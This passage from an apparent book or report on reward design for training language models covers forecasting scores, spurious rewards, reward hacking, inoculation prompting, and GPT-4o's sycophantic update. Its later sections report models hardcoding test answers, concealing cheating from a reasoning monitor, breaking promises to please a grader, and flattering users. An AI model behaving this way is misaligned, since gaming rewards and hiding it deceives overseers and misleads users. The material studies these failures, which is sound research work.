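where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, so trainers use the negative of the score as the reward. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores exactly 0.25.

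Suppose the true chance of rain tomorrow is 70 per cent.

| Forecast | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast has the best average score. If an event has true probability $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an average score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, where lower is better. The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

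A scoring rule can look reasonable without rewarding honest forecasts. If the chance of rain is 70% and the penalty is the distance between forecast and result, a forecaster who says 70% loses 0.42 on average, while one who says rain is certain loses only 0.30. A model trained on this penalty would learn to exaggerate, even though the weather was the same. Choosing a score that rewards honesty takes mathematics that someone has to know before the first event.

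The training algorithm can also undo the effect of a proper score. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found that standard GRPO made their forecasting model overconfident, which they attributed to the algorithm's division by the standard deviation of rewards.

For example, suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening and a group contains two forecasts, 90 per cent and 100 per cent. The bolder forecast scores 0.01 higher if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't, so the 90 per cent forecast scores better on average. But GRPO rescales both gaps to the same size, so the bolder forecast gets an advantage of +1 nine times out of ten and −1 the other time, for an average of +0.8. In the experiment, 39.3 per cent of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with only 7.9 per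 cent without this rescaling.

But removing the division led the model to mix Chinese with English and write fragments of nonsense. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations. These penalties come from a view of how a forecaster should write and could not have been derived from the outcomes of events.

### What training on events has achieved

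The 2025 model had 14 billion parameters and was trained on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, plus 100,000 generated ones. Its best version, which combined seven forecasts for each question, scored 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, where lower is better. The model scored 0.215 before this training, and OpenAI's much larger o1 scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices did considerably better than all of these, at 0.151.

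A follow-up used a different proper score, based on logarithms, and improved another model's Brier score by 27 per cent, from 0.247 to 0.179, on questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, also report that calibration error fell by half. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events that it calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time.)

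These authors have a commercial interest in the method. Three of the five in 2025, and all four in 2026, worked at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the platform that generates such questions. However, *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Chinese universities and research institutes, also reports improvements. The researchers had three small models search the web and forecast the next day's events, then updated the models once the results were in. Accuracy and calibration generally improved over eight days of training.

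A third group, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) at the company Future Principle, report as their headline result in *Do Your Own Research* that a model they trained scored 0.254 on 265 Polymarket questions, slightly better than the 0.256 scored by Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who answered 50 per cent to every question would have beaten both models. The test was hard because the researchers had left out questions on which the betting was already lopsided, but the market's prices still scored 0.189. The model's calibration did improve substantially, with its error falling from 0.185 to 0.128.

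The studies show that a forecaster can be trained on observed events without relying on anyone's opinion of its forecasts. The designer also doesn't need a view on whether an outcome, such as rain, is good. The score's only built-in preference is for accuracy, which is close to the minimum a reward needs. Choosing what to forecast introduces other preferences. Han and colleagues, for example, had a language model remove questions that didn't concern a "meaningful real-world outcome".

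### Who reads the result

Before an event can provide a training signal, someone or something has to determine whether it happened. *Future-as-Label* used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to make that decision from later news, and discarded questions the model couldn't answer with high confidence.

Turtel and colleagues argue that its mistakes only add noise, because it never sees the forecasts. It is true that the forecaster can't talk it into a verdict. But mistakes that lean one way would still affect what the forecaster learns. Suppose the reader never invents an event but overlooks a quarter of those that happen, perhaps because the local press barely covered them. An event with a 60 per cent chance will then go into the record as "yes" with a probability of

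$$0 + (1 - 0 - 0.25) \times 0.6 = 0.45$$

This is the same formula as for verifier errors, with the probability of the event replacing the intended reward. The best forecast under the Brier score is now 45 per cent. The score rewards accurate probabilities of what the record will show, which match the probabilities of what will happen only if the record is accurate.

Han and colleagues used separate programs to retrieve answers from different websites instead of one general program. A typical question asked whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a given day would be between 84 and 85°F. Even so, over five days, an average of 35.65 per cent of the questions had no answer that could be retrieved at the scheduled time. Some results came out late, and organisers had postponed or cancelled some events. The researchers also dropped those questions. The training set therefore contains only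 events that somebody managed to label, which is partly why events seem not to need anyone to label them.

### Whether Zelenskyy wore a suit

In 2025 Polymarket took bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would be photographed or filmed wearing a suit between 22 May and 30 June. On 24 June he went to a NATO event in a jacket and trousers that appeared to be made from the same fabric. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* notes that the BBC called the outfit a suit.

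Polymarket passes disputes to UMA, a service in which holders of a digital token vote on the answer in proportion to their holdings. "Yes" never got more than 7.26 per cent in any of the three votes, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*, and the market settled on "no" on 8 July. People had traded $242 million on the question.

Some people who lost money alleged that large token holders had rigged the vote. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* found no proof of this and noted that UMA had already decided in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit. It also quoted a menswear expert who told WIRED that the clothes met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people wouldn't consider them one.

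The two sides disagreed about the meaning of "suit", which the question's author had left to whoever read the answer. Everyone could see the photographs, so clearer ones wouldn't have settled the dispute.

UMA penalises voters who end up in the minority, so each has a reason to vote for whatever they expect the others to choose. When the facts are clear, this presumably favours the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* adds that the tokens lose value if people stop trusting the votes. But when the meaning of a word is in doubt, the voters are partly forecasting each other, and a model trained on the result learns to forecast the voters.

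The recorded outcome can differ from the event even when it is clear what happened. In 2026, traders on Polymarket bet on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by 31 May. The company sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but did not disclose the sale until 1 June. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that 98.6 per cent of the voting power supported "no". A forecaster who had confidently predicted the sale would have been correct but would have received almost the worst possible reward.

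### How much a rare dispute matters

A Polymarket spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that only 0.2 per cent of the site's contracts go to a vote. At that rate, a training set of 10,000 typical questions would include about 20 disputed ones. Even if the voters got all 20 wrong, the error rate would be 0.2 per cent, far below the 40 per cent of reversed rewards that Qwen2.5-7B withstood. The suit dispute therefore hardly matters for training a general forecaster.

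The share of disputed contracts looks less reassuring when measured by value. Bloomberg's *nine crypto whales dominate polymarket disputes worth billions* counted 230 contracts decided by vote in April 2026 alone, on which people had traded more than $1 billion. The Wall Street Journal found that in nearly one dispute in five over the previous year, at least one voter had money on the result. The disputes were often about questions that people cared about a great deal, such as whether a truce between Israel and the Lebanese government counted as a ceasefire with Hezbollah, where 87 per cent of the votes were for yes. A model used mainly for questions about war and diplomacy would encounter many more disputes than the average suggests.

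The 0.2 per cent figure is also low partly because Polymarket tries to write clear yes-or-no questions and often issues clarifications to head off disputes. If it asked vague questions, such as whether the year had gone well for Ukraine, nearly every contract would need a vote.

A carefully written question can therefore leave very little to decide afterwards. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis contains almost all the theory needed to judge an answer, so once people agree on the statement, the kernel can check the answer regardless of why the question was asked. The Dallas question needs slightly more, since someone has to trust a thermometer and choose whose reading counts. The suit question left voters to decide what counted as a suit. If its author had defined a suit as a matching jacket and trousers, the photographs would probably have settled the bet within minutes. The definition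 would still have been a human choice, but the traders would have known about it before they bet.

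## How random and reframed rewards change what a model learns

A coin toss used as a verifier has a $J$ of 0, so a model trained on its scores should learn nothing. Yet some models become much better at mathematics when trained this way, which is hard to explain if a reward changes a model by conveying what its designers want.

### Reward as a cause

Alex Turner argued against that idea in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner doubts that training usually produces agents that pursue reward. Turner also claims that a reward is an event in training that changes the network, or "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and doesn't express how good an outcome is the way a utility function does.

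Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" and imagining someone who presses a cognition-updater button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to tidy up, even if the robot never thinks about the button. If the room has blue walls, they are present at every press too, but few people would expect the robot to start tidying for their sake.

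Critics of the essay mostly accept this mechanism but expect different results from it. Paul Christiano replied that an agent would learn to pursue the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Lukas Finnveden argued that a model trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what will impress the rater. Turner answered that selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it, and that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness itself. But he also allowed that training on many kinds of task might strengthen thoughts about reward, because tasks as different as mazes and sonnets have little in common except reward.

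Another critic, Chris van Merwijk, thinks the disagreement is partly about words. Someone can call a reward function an "objective" and still believe that it affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations the network already performs. Both sides can accept this account of how rewards work, and it suggests that a reward's effect depends heavily on what the network could already do.

### Training by coin toss

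In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical version of Alibaba's small language model, with randomly assigned rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Other bad rewards also raised accuracy, by 24.6 points for training on incorrect answers and 16.4 points for rewarding only an answer's format, according to figures from the paper that Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quote.

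Shao and colleagues found that the model often wrote code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65 per cent of its answers before training with spurious rewards and in over 90 per cent afterwards. Training had apparently strengthened an existing tendency that happened to be useful.

The same rewards often produced no gains in Meta's Llama 3 or in OLMo 2, an openly documented model family. Gupta and Joshi add that even Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on problems from AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's release.

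### Clipping, strength or memory

Random rewards should raise each token's probability about as often as they lower it. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each step, makes these changes uneven. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.5 reaches it at 0.6, but a token with a probability of 0.85 would reach it only at 1.02, and a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore never limits increases for the most likely tokens, so random updates could gradually strengthen whatever the model already tends to write.

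In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on random rewards and found that clipping affected at most 0.2 per cent of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Turning clipping off often improved the model, so clipping can't be the whole explanation.

They propose instead that strong models benefit because most of their answers are already right, which leaves few wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. In support, they report that a Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards. That run did not use clipping, and training broke down soon afterwards, but the model also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen mathematics model did not make similar gains.

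The mathematics behind this explanation is less helpful than it looks. Chen and colleagues define the "damage" from random scoring as the encouragement that right answers should have received but didn't. If $n_c$ of $G$ answers are right, the average damage is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c\,(G - n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the damage is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right, so the stronger model loses less. But a perfect reward would have supplied the same amounts of encouragement, 4 and 1.75, so random rewards destroy the entire signal on average, however strong the model is. The formula helps explain why random rewards harm strong models less, but not why those models improve.

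In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 problems. They gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1. A related Qwen model, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", completed the question with "it true that $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power?" and correctly answered 7. On a newer test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed no problems exactly.

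If a model has already memorized the answers, training may only need to make it retrieve them more often. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

### Problems that no model has seen

To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates long arithmetic expressions from random numbers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these problems and tested it on another 300, in separate experiments with five-step and ten-step calculations. The answers often had many decimal places, so the correct reward gave partial credit to close answers.

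Correct rewards produced steady improvement, and the trained model eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained one. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, while reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's arithmetic. Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards succeeded on MATH-500 mainly because of memorised problems.

Some of that success may also reflect low scores recorded before training, which made the gains look larger. Chandak and colleagues looked at seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had under-reported how well the models did before training. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored worse than the original model did when properly tested. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the fixed wording placed around each question, substantially lowered its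 scores before training. Much of the apparent gain from training brought the model back to the level it had reached without the template.

Memory and formatting probably account for much of the 21.4 points. But they can't account for every gain from random rewards, because later experiments found gains on newly generated problems.

### The same rewards for two models

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved versions of OLMo 2 from different points in its original training and trained them further on newly generated school arithmetic problems, with either correct or random rewards. They also proved that their random rewards carried no information about correctness. Training with random rewards never used the answer key, so replacing the key with any other would not change the probability of any training run.

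An early version of OLMo 2 hardly improved with either correct or random rewards. A version from the end of pretraining, which initially got 2.5 per cent of the problems right, gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards but only 4.3 from random ones. The next stage, "mid-training", used more carefully chosen and task-focused text. A version from shortly after mid-training began initially got 13.5 per cent right and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards.

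Chen and colleagues would expect the later version to do better because more of its own answers were right. Mao and colleagues tested this by recording answers from each version, with random rewards, and training both versions on the same recordings. When trained on the earlier version's answers, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one gained 0.6. When trained on the later version's answers, the later version gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. The answers and rewards were identical within each comparison, so the difference must have come from the model being trained.

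The prompt also affected the results. In another experiment, the researchers replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. In one of 32 runs, a model's score on real problems rose from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When they removed the instruction too, scores stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. Although the instruction contained no mathematics to learn from, it presumably prompted the model to produce mathematical behaviour that random updates could strengthen.

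These gains are erratic. Across 12 versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10. This may help explain why Shao and colleagues saw little benefit in OLMo 2. Even the 26.8-point average came mostly from four of eight runs.

In the experiment with recorded answers, the best of 16 runs reached 80 per cent, but random rewards can't show which run is best. Picking it out requires testing the runs against correct answers, so a developer without an answer key could expect only the average gain of 4.5 points.

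A reward that carries no information about success can still improve a model if the model already has abilities that training can draw out. Improvement after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward measured what its designers intended. Training a second copy of the model on random rewards would be a useful check, since any gain the two copies share can't have come from information in the reward.

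Correct rewards may also work largely by drawing out existing abilities. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares a small Qwen model before and after ordinary GRPO training in mathematics. The two versions' preferred tokens differed at only about 4 per cent of positions. Using the trained model's preferred token at those positions, and sampling from the untrained model everywhere else, recovered 90.5 per cent of the improvement. But identifying those positions required the trained model, so the training had still added something valuable. Informative rewards can also add far more than random ones, as with OLMo 2, which gained 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones.

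### Permission to cheat

OLMo 2 learned different amounts from random rewards when the prompt changed. A prompt might also affect what a model learns from an informative reward, including one it earns by cheating.

Suppose a coding model writes a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, and the verifier gives the program a reward of 1. In one training run, the model's instructions are to write a program that works on any input. In another, they are to pass these tests by any method, since nothing else matters. The model cheats in the same way and gets the same reward in both runs, but it violates its instructions only in the first.

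The second run used inoculation prompting, in which trainers ask for or permit the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, then remove that wording before people use the model. They hope the model will learn to cheat when it has permission, without becoming more dishonest in general. They don't expect the wording to stop the cheating during training, because the reward still favours it.

That hope responds to a finding about how misbehaviour spreads. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on it in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite that work as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models misbehave on other kinds of prompt as well. They suggest that the models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate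 from doing the task. ("Grader" is their word for the automated process that scores a model's outputs.)

Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting, which brings what the trainers ask for closer to what they reward, as a partial remedy. They also cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which the technique still led to undesirable behaviour elsewhere. So changing the prompt can change how far misbehaviour spreads, but it doesn't make a faulty reward safe.

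### Describing the reward to the model

If permission helps by making the prompt match what is rewarded, describing the reward accurately might help too. Yan and Hewitt (2026) tested such descriptions in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, but they wanted to make cheating easier to detect, not to stop it from spreading.

Researchers trained three models on three tasks with rewards that contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned a reward. In another, the model scored pairs of responses that people had rated equally, and earned more for favouring the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Anthropic's Claude. The third task rewarded programs that passed some but not all of their tests.

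By the end of training, the models cheated 87 per cent of the time on average. Their written reasoning rarely revealed this, even though nobody had penalised them for discussing it. On the first task, models kept reasoning about how to stay within the limit and then wrote far more than it allowed. A second language model that read the reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of the cheating.

Yan and Hewitt then trained the models again with a description of the reward. For each question, half of the sampled answers came from prompts that included the description, such as a statement that responses over the limit received high rewards. The update used the same question without the description, so that the model would learn to mention the reward unprompted. After this training, the monitor flagged 85 per cent of the cheating.

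The description changed what the models wrote about their behaviour far more than it changed the behaviour itself. The average rate of cheating fell only from 87 to 79 per cent, and nearly all of the fall came from one model on the word-limit task, where the rate dropped from 100 to 45 per cent. Without that case, the average fell from 85 to 83.5 per cent.

This supports the idea that a model can learn different things from the same reward depending on how the reward is described, but it is only indirect evidence about inoculation prompting. The descriptions explained what the reward favoured but didn't call it acceptable, and the main experiments didn't measure whether misbehaviour spread to other tasks.

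### What a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues asked whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader wants. Ordinary behaviour can't show this when the same actions would please the grader and help the user. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt doesn't solve the problem, since a capable model may suspect a test.

They therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training two copies of it on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, a grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise.

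| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

Compared with documents favouring honesty, documents favouring task completion roughly doubled the odds of breaking the promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. Both versions came from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 model that OpenAI released.

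The grader and the leaders needed opposite preferences because, in earlier experiments where the documents described only one party's preferences, models tended to assume that other parties agreed. One model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law favoured a particular coding style, inferred that the leaders must support the law, and adopted the style. Without the contrast, the researchers could have mistaken a tendency to please users for a tendency to please the grader.

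They also applied the method to coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Across 14 evaluations, the o3 versions increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than others. Their choices among the other parties' preferences changed comparatively little. In a separate model trained to exploit rewards, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

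These results favour Turner's critics, at least for a model that has had a great deal of reinforcement learning. The late version of o3 used some representation of its grader to decide what to do, and Turner's concession about varied training may explain how it acquired one. The results don't show that o3 had become a "reward optimizer" in Turner's sense, since breaking the promise also completed the task. A model could pursue the grader's approval in such cases and still refuse a reward for doing nothing.

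### Interpreting rewards or reinforcing habits

A model trained with GRPO can't literally interpret a reward that it never receives as input. It therefore can't take a 1 for cheating to mean "you got away with it" after an ordinary prompt and "you did what we asked" after a permissive one.

There is a simpler explanation. GRPO makes an answer more likely *given its prompt*, so the two kinds of prompt lead it to strengthen different habits:

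$$P(\text{cheat} \mid \text{asked for a working program}) \quad\text{or}\quad P(\text{cheat} \mid \text{told that cheating is fine})$$

The second habit gives a model no particular reason to cheat without permission. Yan and Hewitt's results fit this explanation too. The description led models to write about the reward. Some of that writing came before highly rewarded answers, and training made such writing more common.

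However, this explanation doesn't account for why cheating on coding tests would affect behaviour on unrelated prompts. For that to happen, the model has to treat the situations as similar. In the text it learned from, people who cheat when told not to presumably tend to be dishonest in other ways, while people who follow an unusual request don't. The model's concepts can therefore determine how far a habit spreads, even if the model never interprets a reward.

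A variation on Mao and colleagues' experiment could test this. Researchers could record one set of cheating answers and rewards, then train two copies of a model on them, one with the ordinary prompt and the other with the permissive prompt. The prompts couldn't affect which answers the copies learned from, so any difference in later misbehaviour would have to come from how each copy connected the cheating to its instructions.

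The learner needs these concepts, but the evaluator doesn't. Someone who knows no arithmetic can train OLMo 2 by tossing coins to decide the rewards, because the model has already learned enough. But checking whether the training worked requires correct answers, and writing an inoculation prompt requires someone who has recognised or at least anticipated the cheating.

Yan and Hewitt's method partly removes the need for such an evaluator, because it can be used without knowing beforehand how a reward is faulty. A language model compares answers that received high and low rewards and proposes descriptions of what the reward favours. The method then keeps the description that most increases an untrained model's reward. For one model on the word-limit task, the method correctly identified that the reward favoured responses of more than 1,351 words.

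That description doesn't show that long answers are a fault, so the monitor also had to be told what the task was for. Even then, it made mistakes on the comparison task. The method said the correct reward favoured near-ties "regardless of response quality", which was fair because people had rated the two responses in every pair as equal, but the monitor flagged some of the correctly trained models as cheating.

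## When a measure and the outcome it stands for come apart

Psychologists had to find out whether their tests measured the intended traits, such as anxiety, long before AI researchers were looking for faulty rewards. Nobody can observe anxiety directly, so psychologists can't check an anxiety test by comparing its scores with people's actual anxiety.

### Checking a test without an answer key

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how researchers could argue for or against such a test. A "construct" is an attribute that researchers assume people have and their test scores reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures that attribute, and researchers have to investigate it whenever they have no fully adequate standard to compare the test against.

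In one of their examples, scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no match.) That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms, but someone who thinks the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. In further studies, the scores have a correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and almost none with students' career aims. A test of ambition should have correlated more strongly with career aims, so anxiety is now the more likely explanation.

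This reasoning depends on beliefs about what goes with anxiety and what goes with ambition. Cronbach and Meehl call such a set of connected beliefs a "nomological network" and argue that a construct gets its meaning from its place in such a network. In a footnote, they thank Sellars, who held a similar view of concepts, for contributing to their thinking.

A psychologist could avoid all this by defining hunger as the hours since an animal last ate. Cronbach and Meehl reply that a theorist who thinks of hunger as a bodily need won't accept the definition, because it ignores how much energy the animal has used. The health assistant's designers could likewise define fitness as a slow pulse. Beta-blockers would then make people fitter by definition, but they wouldn't help a user who wanted to climb stairs without getting out of breath.

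They also discuss coaching, which is close to what reinforcement learning does to a model. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and also improves their schoolwork, the test may still be a good measure of intellectual ability. If it raises only the score, the test is a poor measure. Scores alone can't distinguish the two cases because they rise in both.

### Construct validity for algorithms

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied these ideas to algorithms. It divides construct validity into seven aspects, which are easy to try out on the pulse reward.

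| Aspect | Question | Pulse as a measure of fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Usually |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | No, it leaves out strength, for example |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same thing? | Not in the bisoprolol trial, where oxygen uptake hardly changed |
| Discriminant | Does it avoid picking up other things? | No, it picks up medication |
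| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that aren't part of it? | Probably not stair-climbing times, if a drug slowed the pulse |
| Hypothesis | Does it support sensible claims about the concept? | It would imply that a pill can make people fit in three hours |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | The assistant recommends the pill |

Computer scientists usually test an algorithm on records they kept out of its training. Jacobs and Wallach point out that this is different from predictive validity. An algorithm that forecasts pulse perfectly for new users would pass this test, whether or not pulse is a good sign of fitness.

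They also warn that agreement with another poorly validated measure can give "a false sense of security". COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that use arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that never led to an arrest.

Researchers have recently applied the same criticism to tests of AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks for language models and found that almost all had weaknesses in what they set out to measure, how they measured it or what they concluded. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem familiar to social scientists. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, calls for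 a formal theory combining the standard units of the physical sciences with psychologists' methods for measuring hidden traits. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) found that construct validity still got limited attention in AI evaluation.

Perrier also stresses that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measurements and scales people choose. This is a useful warning about comparing scores from different tests. It would be a flawed definition of capability, though, because no test could then measure the wrong thing.

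### The algorithm that predicted costs

American hospitals run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses, to patients with complex health needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used software product using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

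The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's costs the following year, and the hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. The algorithm's inputs didn't include race. It learned by ordinary prediction instead of reinforcement learning, but the designers still had to choose an outcome for it to learn from, and they chose cost.

The scores predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients later cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5 per cent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the scores against later spending would have found little sign of bias.

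The researchers also checked the scores against medical records. At the 97th percentile, where the system automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the reasons may include difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system.

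More cost data wouldn't have helped. Suppose, as a simplification, that each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending on a white patient and $1,500 on a Black patient. If the algorithm correctly predicts a cost of $6,000 for both, the white patient has three conditions and the Black patient has four. The researchers wrote that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health". More billing data would make the predictions more precise without changing the difference in illness.

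A simulation estimated the effect on selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They then trained three new algorithms in the same way, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm put at or above the 97th percentile.

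| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three found expensive and ill patients reasonably well, so a designer who looked only at the first two columns could have defended any of them. But the figure in the last column nearly doubles from top to bottom.

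Doctors corrected very little of the bias, although the hospital asked them to consider enrolling anyone whose score was above the 55th percentile. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

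Counting chronic conditions also takes some theory. A condition enters the records only if somebody diagnoses it, so patients who see doctors less often may look healthier than they are. If this affected Black patients more, the true gap in health was wider than the recorded gap. The blood tests and blood pressure readings helped because they didn't depend on a diagnosis, though someone still had to take them.

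The original algorithm would have been adequate for an insurer who only wanted to forecast spending. The researchers accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since the programme existed partly to reduce costs. Medical records could show that patients' costs did not always match how ill they were, but somebody had to decide that places in the programme should go to the sickest patients rather than the most expensive.

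### ChatGPT's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained it was obsequious. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

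Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that might have confirmed this. The company released the model on the basis of the favourable results and later called this "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a weak check because OpenAI judged it partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to collect thumbs-ups would do well in the trial. Jacobs and Wallach describe this false sense of security, in which two measures agree because they share a fault.

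Silver and Sutton could fairly reply that they don't mean outcomes like a thumbs-up. People give it right after reading an answer, before acting on the advice, like the shoppers' first ratings in the hindsight study. OpenAI similarly said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". However, the trial also covered how people used the model, and those results didn't stop the release either.

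OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the earlier version of the model. It promised to test for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions and block a launch over bad behaviour even when trials with users looked good. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who went further and called any use of thumbs-up data risky. That seems too strict for thumbs-down ratings, which can point to mistakes that nobody at the company would have found.

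### When a proxy is hackable

Unlike the hospital algorithm, which couldn't change its patients' costs, a model in reinforcement learning can raise its score by changing its behaviour, so a small mismatch between the measure and the goal may grow during training.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact definition of when this is possible. A proxy is the reward that designers use in place of the true one. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the expected totals that policy $\pi$ earns under each. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

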